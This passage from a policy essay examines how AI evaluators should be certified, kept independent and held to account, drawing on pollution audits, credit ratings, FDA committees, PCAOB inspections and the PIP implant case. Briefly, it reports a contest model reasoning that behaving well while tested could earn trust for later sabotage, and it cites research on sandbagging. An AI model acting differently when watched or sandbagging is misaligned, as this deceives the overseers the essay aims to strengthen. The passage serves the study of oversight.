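The objection is strong against requiring degrees or years of service, but much weaker against a practical exam. Anyone could sit an exam that asks candidates to find planted faults, including a self-taught hacker whom no company has ever hired, so it might well enlarge the pool. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, with separate tracks for different specialisms, so that a good model tester would not also have to qualify in law. During the shortage, uncertified specialists could also work under an accredited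 organisation that takes responsibility for the result. State laws have begun to set their own tests of expertise, and legislators should leave room for these people.

### Why competence has to be tested again

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. This was because models had improved until the tasks were too short to measure the strongest ones properly, not because METR's staff had become less able.

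A certificate can also become outdated. Kalkar and colleagues mention a privacy credential that its holders renew every two years. On that schedule, an AI evaluator who passed an exam in December 2024 could still have been certified in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. The exam is very unlikely to have covered how to investigate hundreds of agents messaging each other.

Evaluators may also become less able to assess models because their tests stop working on models that can recognise a test. In one transcript from Treutlein's contest, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether a request was real or a test, and the observation that good behaviour might earn trust for later sabotage. That model made no serious attempt to hide its intentions. Testing one that did would require different methods, and possibly a different kind of evaluator.

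Renewal should therefore depend on what has changed as well as on the date. The AI Security Institute has suggested that models may need fresh testing after a significant update, when they gain new tools, or when outside researchers find new ways to draw out their abilities. Those would be reasonable times to re-examine evaluators too, at least on the skill affected. A lawyer's knowledge of trade secrets, for example, doesn't become obsolete when a model becomes able to run for a week without supervision.

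The new exam should include kinds of faults that candidates haven't practised on. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on some types of lie and tested them on others. On the unfamiliar lies, more access to the model's internals didn't always improve detection, although larger detectors still helped. An evaluator's methods could likewise work on familiar faults but not on unfamiliar ones, and a test built only from familiar faults wouldn't reveal this.

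### Testing a person or a team

Oversight calls for at least five kinds of skill, and the tests for them look quite different.

| Skill | A typical question on the job | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can this model do with its safeguards off? | A model with an ability the examiner has hidden |
| Security | Could the model get out of its test environment? | A practice network with a known hole |
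| Organisational audit | Do staff follow the company's safety policy? | Mock records and interviews that contain one false claim |
| Law | Does this finding have to go to a regulator? | A written case with an agreed answer |
| Risk judgment | How likely is serious harm, given patchy evidence? | Scored forecasts over many questions |

Organisational audit may be the hardest of these to examine because there is little existing practice to copy. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for assessing an AI company's risk culture or internal processes.

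Nobody is likely to be excellent at all five, so the natural choice is a team of specialists. Checking each member's certificate can overstate the team's competence when a finding depends on several people. Suppose a security specialist has to notice a gap in the logs, an organisational auditor has to learn from interviews that someone switched the logging off on purpose, and a lawyer has to recognise that this breaks a reporting duty. If each succeeds 90% of the time, all three would look strong in individual exams, but the team would find the breach only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and less if they don't talk to each other.

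A team can also do better than its members' separate results suggest. In Treutlein's contest, the agent produced the evidence and the human noticed what the agent had overlooked. Examiners should therefore test a team together if it will issue a joint report, and let it use the software it would use at work. This matters more as evaluators have AI agents do more of the reading, the way the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack did.

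Individual tests still make sense where one person can do damage alone, such as by signing off a report or handling instructions for making a pathogen. They also show whether a team's result depends on one exceptional member. If a team passes because its only biologist found every biological fault, and she then leaves for a developer, the team should have to retake that part of the exam.

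## How payment, appointment and personal ties affect an overseer's findings

In the worked example, experts with ties to the company reported only half of the breaches they found, but that figure was invented. A proficiency test can't supply a real figure, because the people taking it have no client to please. An evaluator could find all 20 planted faults in a test and still not report a real fault in a paying customer's model. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers could compare what overseers reported under different arrangements.

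### Six kinds of tie

Payment affects how much an evaluator examines as well as what it reports. A developer that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for three weeks of testing, and an evaluator that accepts a low fee may skip the expensive tests.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can influence the findings without getting anyone to change a report. Suppose five evaluators are all honest, but some are stricter than others. If the developer chooses among them, the most lenient will get most of the work.

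Once the work has begun, a developer's power to end the contract can influence an evaluator's findings. This applies even to an evaluator that charges nothing, because the developer can withhold its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees commonly counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each and exceed both thresholds with every client.

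An evaluator who owns shares in an AI developer has a personal reason to want its launches to go well, whoever pays for the audit. Former employees are especially likely to own shares, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often can't cash them out for some time.

An overseer who used to work for the company knows where it keeps its embarrassing records, but may also take an old colleague's word for something a stranger would check. The hope of a future job there mainly leads an overseer to soften the report. Drug companies later paid 66 of 107 doctors who had advised the US government on drug approvals, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Later advisers could reasonably expect some money too, though the figure doesn't show that these doctors expected it when they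 gave their advice.

Friendship and shared belief are harder to detect because no money changes hands. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* uses "intellectual bias" to mean holding a view so firmly that it may affect one's judgment. An evaluator who thinks talk of dangerous AI is mostly hype may stop testing after the model's first refusal, while one who has built a career on warning about deceptive models may mistake an ordinary bug for deception.

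### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment and appointment comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's state pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some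 auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed their audits in several ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
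- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

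Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% were over it in repeat checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%.

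These results give a rough value for Q, the share of breaches that an auditor both discovers and reports. At the ordinary plants, the repeat checks put 44.3% of readings over the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5%, so Q was about 0.35. At the reformed plants, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, for a Q of about 0.86. (This treats the repeat checks as the truth and ignores false alarms.)

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked at a reformed plant, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors taking the better jobs. Because the same firm could be fairly honest at one plant and misleading at another, a test of an auditor's character or skill would have missed most of the problem.

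Plants under the reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under ordinary audits. The size of this difference is less certain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

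Nobody knows how much each part of the reform contributed, because random assignment, central payment, a much higher fee and repeat checks all began together at the same plants. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began a year later. That suggests the bonus helped, but it started at every reformed plant at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee without measuring anything, and if plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A law that copied only the central payment might not produce the same results.

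AI evaluations would be harder to reform in this way. A second team could measure the same chimney a week later or rerun automated tests on a frozen copy of a model, but it couldn't as easily repeat a judgment about whether a company's managers take safety seriously. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the few that can test frontier models.

### Government recognition and credit ratings

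Gujarat's auditors had government certificates, and the companies that rated American bonds before the 2008 financial crisis had something similar. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the issuers (the companies and banks that sell the bonds), according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

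The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, officially recognized a few credit rating agencies. It published no criteria for choosing them, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the number to the original three, as the Mercatus Center recounts. Other rules required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so a high rating from one of these agencies was very valuable to an issuer. But the law barred the SEC from overseeing the agencies' rating methods. The SEC noted in a 2003 report that issuers' payments to the agencies could create a conflict of interest, and Congress passed a reform act in 2006, but issuers continued to pay the agencies.

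Banks had meanwhile begun to bundle home loans into securities and ask for AAA, the top rating, which traditionally meant a chance of failure below 1%. If a rating agency's employee doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, the policy analyst Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Managers threatened to fire analysts who lost business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody’s, S&P*. The agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. From July 2007, the two largest agencies downgraded the vast majority of their AAA-rated mortgage securities to junk.

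Issuers' payments were one of several causes. The Senate investigators also blamed inaccurate models and too few staff, which are failures of competence and capacity. The economists Cole and Cooley think the main problem was the government's use of ratings in its own rules. Those rules did create much of the demand for high ratings. But Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Weak models alone wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

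Scholl expects the same failure from independent verification organizations if AI companies can choose among them. He argues that state-licensed verifiers would still compete to be quick and cheap. He adds that making the AI companies' customers pay for verification might not help much, because customers wouldn't bear all the harm from a dangerous model and some might prefer a lenient verifier.

He also thinks random assignment would solve one problem but create another, because evaluators who can't win clients have no reason to improve. The Gujarat bonus suggests a way to give them one. Auditors there couldn't compete for plants, but those among the most accurate could earn 50% more. A state could similarly give more work to the AI evaluators whose findings hold up best when someone repeats their tests.

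### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Random assignment works less well when nearly all the best-qualified people have ties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had this difficulty with the outside experts who vote on questions about new drugs, since doctors who know a disease well have often worked for the companies that make treatments for it. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined whether such ties were associated with votes in the companies' favour.

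Pham-Kanter analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only tie was to the sponsor, the company behind the drug, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member tied only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, or about an 83% chance on the same assumption.

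*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found no clear difference between committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors and members with no ties. The odds of favouring the sponsor were 1.16 times as high for members with ties to both, a gap that chance could easily produce. Members who took fees called honoraria from both sides were less likely to favour the sponsor. Someone with several clients may lose little by disappointing one of them. Many companies may also hire the same experts because those experts are known for sound judgment.

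The study doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote. A company may invite doctors onto its board because they already like its drug, and a vote for the drug may be correct. Pink Sheet reported that an earlier study of 221 meetings, by the campaign group Public Citizen, found only a weak relationship and concluded that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. Pham-Kanter had much more data, which probably explains why she detected a pattern that earlier researchers missed.

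An overseer with ties to several companies may still favor the interests those companies share. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* describes a chronic lung disease panel on which three drug companies each had ties to 11 of the 12 members. All three companies sold drugs for the disease, so they could all gain if the panel decided that more people had it. Likewise, an AI expert with equal stakes in three developers may judge fairly between their models but still have a reason to oppose an industry-wide pause.

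Excluding people with ties has drawbacks too. Cooper and Riskind's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that after Congress effectively kept advisers with conflicts off FDA committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and they became more likely to vote for approval. A rule meant to protect the committees from drug companies may have made them easier to persuade. The evidence on the ties themselves was mixed. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one.

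### Experts who own shares in AI developers

The FDA's difficulty is more severe in frontier AI, because many of the experts own shares in the companies they would judge. Brundage and colleagues propose different rules for different members of an audit team. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit, should own no direct shares in the audited company and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Other members may keep their shares but should disclose them. Someone who recently left the company could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

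They argue for leniency toward the rest of the team because strict exclusion could leave too few qualified people. This concern is hard to dismiss, given what happened at the FDA. If only ten people can test a model for a certain biological risk and seven own shares in its developer, excluding all shareholders leaves three people, who may all be unavailable.

It usually makes sense to treat direct and indirect shares differently. A rule that treated them alike would disqualify nearly everyone with a pension, even though indirect holders usually have much less at stake. Suppose a bad audit report would cut a developer's value by 5%. A former employee with $2 million in its shares would lose $100,000, while an auditor with $200,000 in a fund that keeps 1% of its money in the developer would lose $100.

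A lead auditor's independence does little good when nobody else on the team can check a specialist's work. For example, the shareholding biologist might run the only biological tests and tell a lead with no knowledge of biology that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could become a front for a subcontractor, and suggest that leads should sign their findings. Signing gives the lead a reason to ask questions, but the lead would still lack the knowledge to judge the answers. It would be better for a second biologist, with no shares, to review the results. That could take a day or two instead of several weeks, so even a very busy person might manage it.

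### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Tie it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any tie the overseer admits to | Leaves the tie in place |
| Recusal (stepping aside from a decision) | Any known tie | Removes the expert when the team may need her most |
| Sale of shares | Ownership | Owners may be unable to sell shares in private companies |
| Waiting periods | Past and hoped-for employment | Shrink a small pool of experts |
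| Pooled funding | Payment by the client | Companies may still control access |
| Assignment by a public body | Choice of auditor by the client | Needs several able evaluators and impartial officials |

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, so there is little reason not to require it. It also helps readers judge how far to trust each finding. If an auditor owns shares in the company, her report of a danger is more believable because it goes against her own interest, but her clean reports deserve less trust. In the earlier example, a clean report from the skilled and independent team cut the chance of a breach from 5% to about 1.3%. With the same rate of false alarms, one from the experts with ties would cut it only to about 3%. But readers can't work that out from a disclosure form, because it doesn't show how often the experts stayed silent.

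Recusal suits a committee better than a small team. If one of 12 committee members steps aside, 11 can still vote, but an audit team that loses its only security specialist has no one qualified to assess security. A compromise is to let the specialist present evidence and answer questions, then leave while others decide whether the company has met the standard. Relias Media quotes Pham-Kanter's warning that "not all ties are alike", and ties like the advisory boards in her study, where an expert works for only one company, should probably be treated more strictly.

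A lead auditor should have to sell her shares, because selling removes the tie completely. An expert who can't sell should take a smaller role until she can. Transferring the shares to a trustee wouldn't help much, because she would still know what she owned.

Waiting periods ought to apply both to overseers who join a developer and to developers' staff who become overseers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The first is easier to defend, since it weakens the temptation to please a future employer, a problem regulators also have with officials who leave for industry. The second does more to reduce competence, because an engineer who waits two years may find that the systems she knew best are no longer in use.

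Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and others. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit at the second of their four levels of assurance might cost $1 million or more. Five companies paying $10 million each could therefore fund up to 50 such audits a year, and a shortage of qualified auditors would probably limit the fund before money did. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

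Pooled funding helps much less if each developer still picks its own evaluator, because developers will keep choosing lenient ones. California has proposed that the state assign auditors, and the Gujarat results support combining assignment with central payment and repeat checks. Assignments should probably last longer than a year, because an auditor surely needs time to learn a frontier developer's business, and Duflo and colleagues point out that frequent changes waste that effort. Koivula and Tlaie would still rotate assessors after a set period, before they grow too close to the company.

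Even if a developer doesn't choose its auditor, it could still undermine the audit by handing over files slowly or keeping its best engineers out of interviews. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI auditors would need a comparable rule, so that refusing access would be worse for a developer than a bad report.

These remedies do little about shared beliefs. An evaluator who owns no shares in the developer and takes no fees from it can still agree with its staff about which dangers to dismiss. The simplest response is to include someone who disagrees, such as a security specialist from banking who has no friends at AI companies, and let her choose some of the tests. She may spend a few days testing for a danger that turns out not to exist, but without her the team might never have checked.

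## How overseers are held to account

A highly skilled evaluator with no ties to the developer can still do the job badly. She may be negligent and clear a model without opening half the logs, or partisan and treat every ambiguous result as a reason to stop a company she dislikes. She may also work carefully with a method that fails. The investigators in Taylor's sandbagging contest, for example, had no client to please but still wrongly accused all three clean models of sandbagging.

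An evaluator's false accusation can cost a developer months of sales, and a danger she misses can hurt people who have never heard of her. Someone has to be able to correct her, and it shouldn't be the developer. But anyone with the power to punish her for a bad finding could also use it to punish her for an accurate one.

### Six ways to correct an overseer

| Mechanism | Who starts it | What evidence it needs | Rough time |
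|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons and methods | The overseer, usually under a duty to publish | Enough detail for a reader to find a mistake | Days or weeks to publish, though a mistake may go unnoticed for years |
| Repeat check | A second body | The same model, files or samples | About two weeks for Gujarat's factory readings, a year or more for company audits |
| Loss of licence | The body that issued it | Proof of serious or repeated failure | Usually months, because the overseer gets time to reply |
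| Civil liability | People who suffered harm | Fault, harm and a link between them | Years, sometimes more than ten |
| Appeal to a court | Whoever the decision hurts | A mistake of law, fact or procedure | Days for an urgent order, months or years for a full ruling |
| Removal | Whoever appointed the overseer | Misconduct in some systems, nothing in others | A day to remove someone, months to find a replacement |

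Publication is the easiest of these to carry out. Readers may be able to find mistakes in an evaluation if the report includes the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but not if it gives only the conclusion "no serious risk found". Some details, such as the steps for making a pathogen, have to stay secret, so the evaluator would give those to a second body instead. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of 170 audit inspectors in 20 countries, found that inspectors believed auditors act on their feedback to avoid public criticism and enforcement. The claim is plausible, although inspectors have an obvious reason to think their work matters.

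The threat of losing a licence does little unless someone checks the work. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates for filing false reports, but they often filed them anyway. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and removal from California's new register would presumably work similarly. Officials may hesitate to use such a power when only a handful of evaluators are available. It would be easier to withdraw a firm's accreditation for one task, such as biological testing, and let it continue the rest.

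### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial audit has a long record of one body checking another's work. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt before the company went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

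Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. One worry was that auditors had become too cosy with the clients who hired them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018). Companies still hire and pay their auditors, but the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors' work.

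The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It selects most audits for review by risk and some at random. Inspectors read the files and interview the audit team. They need to show only that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, without proving that the client's accounts were wrong. This makes failures much easier to establish than in a lawsuit, which usually requires someone to have lost money.

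Inspection is still slow. The board published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms in August 2026, and most of the audits it inspected probably covered 2024 accounts.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Some foreign companies that sell shares in the United States have auditors in countries that bar PCAOB inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate their earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspectable auditors were simply better all along. But the countries that refused inspectors may have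 differed in other ways.

Every auditor of American listed companies faces inspection, so researchers can't compare inspected and uninspected auditors within the country. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead looked at how harshly inspectors had criticised each firm and what the firm did next. They studied adverse opinions on internal controls, which are an auditor's warnings that a client's own checks on its accounts have a serious flaw. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm with few criticisms (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with many (the 90th). Audit fees also rose, at least at the firms inspected every year, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. According to the version published in 2017, earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American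 audits.

The economist Daniel Aobdia studied the board's confidential data and found that inspections had mixed effects, as Kellogg Insight describes. After inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, and its partners spent 20% more. The client later had to correct its accounts less often. But when an audit passed inspection, as about 72% did, its quality fell the following year, perhaps because the auditors knew that the board was now less likely to come back. Kalkar and colleagues propose rechecking some of an AI evaluator's work at random. Aobdia's findings are another reason to do so, and to continue after an evaluator gets a good result.

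It also matters who does the rechecking. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that the board's reports could be used to tell better auditors from worse ones, but found no evidence that the profession's own peer reviews could be. AI evaluators who know one another well and hope to work together would probably inspect each other's work poorly.

### Falling deficiency rates and a new board

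The PCAOB's most-watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence. For the four biggest firms together, it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). It dropped to 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, with 64 audits inspected at each firm. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

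Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures don't describe all audits. A faulted audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. In an industry analysis published by NACD, inspectors had faulted 1,451 of 4,668 audits between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major correction of the client's accounts. The analysis treats the remaining 99% as confirmed, which goes too far because undetected errors don't get corrected.

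EY credits its improvement, from 28% to 5% in one year, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance produced the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It raises the possibility that the inspectors' superiors removed findings. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board and can then ask the SEC to review the final one, and the law keeps both steps secret.

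BDO's rate also fell, from 60% to 34%, which fits a general improvement in audits or more lenient inspection of all firms better than special favours for the four biggest. But because appeals are secret, the public can't tell whether auditors improved or the inspector became more lenient. Any body that inspects AI evaluators should at least publish how many draft findings it withdrew, and why.

The suspicion has grown because the SEC recently replaced most of the board. The SEC appoints the board's members, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to remove them without giving a reason. The chair, Erica Williams, had left by the end of July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 that year and penalties fell by half. Williams's permanent successor, who took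 office in February 2026, is a retired EY auditor. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations often change the board, so the replacements alone don't prove that anyone wanted gentler inspections.

Removal is the fastest of the six mechanisms and the easiest to misuse. Requiring a stated cause, such as neglect or misconduct, and letting a court review that cause would protect overseers from being removed for unpopular findings. These rules would also protect an overseer who is honest and hard-working but usually wrong, so overseers' work would still need repeat checks.

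The PCAOB may soon inspect fewer individual audit files. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the PCAOB's rule on audit firms' quality controls, and the board's chair plans to focus more on these controls and less on individual files, according to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This has some merit, because Aobdia found the largest gains where inspectors had also criticised a firm's wider systems. But a firm's staff can ignore an excellent manual, and an inspector would discover that from the files.

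The board can also press firms to fix their quality controls. It has to keep its criticisms of those controls secret for 12 months, and may publish them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then (PCAOB, 2026). In March 2026 it published criticisms that one firm hadn't addressed in time. An AI evaluator should get much less than 12 months to fix such problems, since developers may release several models in that time.

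### Suing the certifier in the PIP case

Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled hundreds of thousands of breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a certifier to approve the manufacturer, and PIP's certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland. PIP closed, and the people convicted over the fraud had little money, so thousands of women sued TÜV.

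In 2013 a court in Toulon found TÜV liable over PIP breast implants and awarded 1,700 women €3,400 each while experts assessed their injuries. TÜV paid €5.8 million, according to *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2015). An appeal court cleared the company two years later. *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to repay the money as a result. France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found against TÜV in May 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The highest court has since definitively confirmed TÜV's liability.

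TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that European law required a certifier to investigate further once it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV's subcontractor had said that it checked PIP's purchasing records. Those records showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

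Under this reasoning, a certifier that had never opened the purchasing records might have had a better defence than one that opened them and missed the problem. If AI evaluators face liability only for warning signs in the files they read, some will read fewer files. To prevent this, the law would need to specify which records they must examine.

Some victims got nothing even where the courts found TÜV at fault. In a separate group of cases, 6,205 women, nearly a third of the claimants, lost because their documents didn't show that their implants were the model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court admitted the other 13,456 claims. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the award at €3,000 for each successful claimant, or about €40 million in all. The Paris court limited TÜV's liability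 to the period after 1 September 2006, which excluded several hundred of the 2,500 women in that case.

Suing an AI evaluator would probably be harder. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a particular model, that the evaluator had been careless, and that the developer would have held the model back if the report had been better. The hospital would also have more reason to sue the developer, which has far more money. A small nonprofit evaluator would go bankrupt long before it paid €40 million, so liability would mean little without compulsory insurance.

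### Whether liability makes evaluators too cautious

An evaluator who can be sued for missing a danger, but not for raising a false alarm, has a reason to raise more alarms. In the earlier example of 2,000 assessments, the skilled and independent team raised 76 real alarms and 95 false ones. Suppose fear of lawsuits leads it to report 80 of the 100 real breaches, but raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. It would then raise 380 false alarms, and only about 17% of its alarms would be real. Developers would soon learn to ignore them. The evaluator might also hedge every sentence until the report has no clear finding, or refuse to assess the most dangerous models.

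The closest evidence comes from inspections, which put a different kind of pressure on auditors than lawsuits do. DeFond and Lennox found that after critical inspections, clients whose accounts really were misstated became more likely to receive an adverse opinion. Auditors who were merely frightened would have issued adverse opinions more or less indiscriminately. Inspectors examine how an auditor reached an opinion, so an auditor can't satisfy them just by issuing adverse ones. A lawsuit starts from the harm, so auditors are probably more tempted to protect themselves that way.

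Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditing done in good faith, provided the auditor follows established best practices. This would protect an evaluator who ran the required tests properly but missed a new kind of deception, but not one who skipped the tests. The proposal works well if the standard is good, but frontier AI has few settled standards, and an evaluator could follow a weak one to the letter and miss something obvious. TÜV's defence was that it had done what the rules required. The protection should therefore end when an evaluator sees a warning sign and doesn't follow it up.

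It also has to stay separate from any protection for developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would make nearly everyone worse off, because a developer could then avoid responsibility by paying for a cheap report.

### Correcting an overseer when the model is already in use

Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a model, and the next day the developer starts using it internally to write code and run experiments. No customer has access to it, and few outsiders know it exists. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover such internal use, and point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

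A lawsuit or a full hearing on the evaluator's licence would take too long to help, and can only make evaluators more careful beforehand. Publication is quick, but the developer may have good reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, and outsiders couldn't test it anyway. The appointing authority could dismiss the evaluator the same day, but the model would still be running and nobody would know any more about whether it was safe. A court could issue an urgent order within days if someone brought it evidence.

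That evidence would most likely come from a repeat check. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a frozen copy of the model and read a sample of that week's logs, and might have an answer within two weeks. Its access would have to be arranged in advance, because spending a month negotiating a contract with the developer would make the check too late. The second team would also need the power to suspend the clearance the first team gave the model, so that the model isn't in use while the second team investigates.

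## Whether expertise, wealth or office gives a right to decide

A second team that can suspend a model's clearance has power over the company that built it and over everyone waiting to use it. Skill, independence and accountability for mistakes make the team more likely to use that power well. But they don't obviously give the team a right to it, when the developer owns the model and the public elected other people.

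The philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command, which is different from sheer power. A developer that controls the servers can keep a model running whatever anyone else thinks, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to accept this.

### The argument from expertise

The case for letting the wisest people rule goes back at least to Plato. Applied to frontier AI, it runs:

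1. Some decisions about releasing models are better than others.
2. Some people know much better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. People who know better should have authority over people who don't.
4. So those people should decide which models companies may release.

Estlund grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that knowing better gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His example is a doctor. A surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. An evaluator that a developer hires has the developer's consent, but not the consent of a hospital that somebody later attacks with the model.

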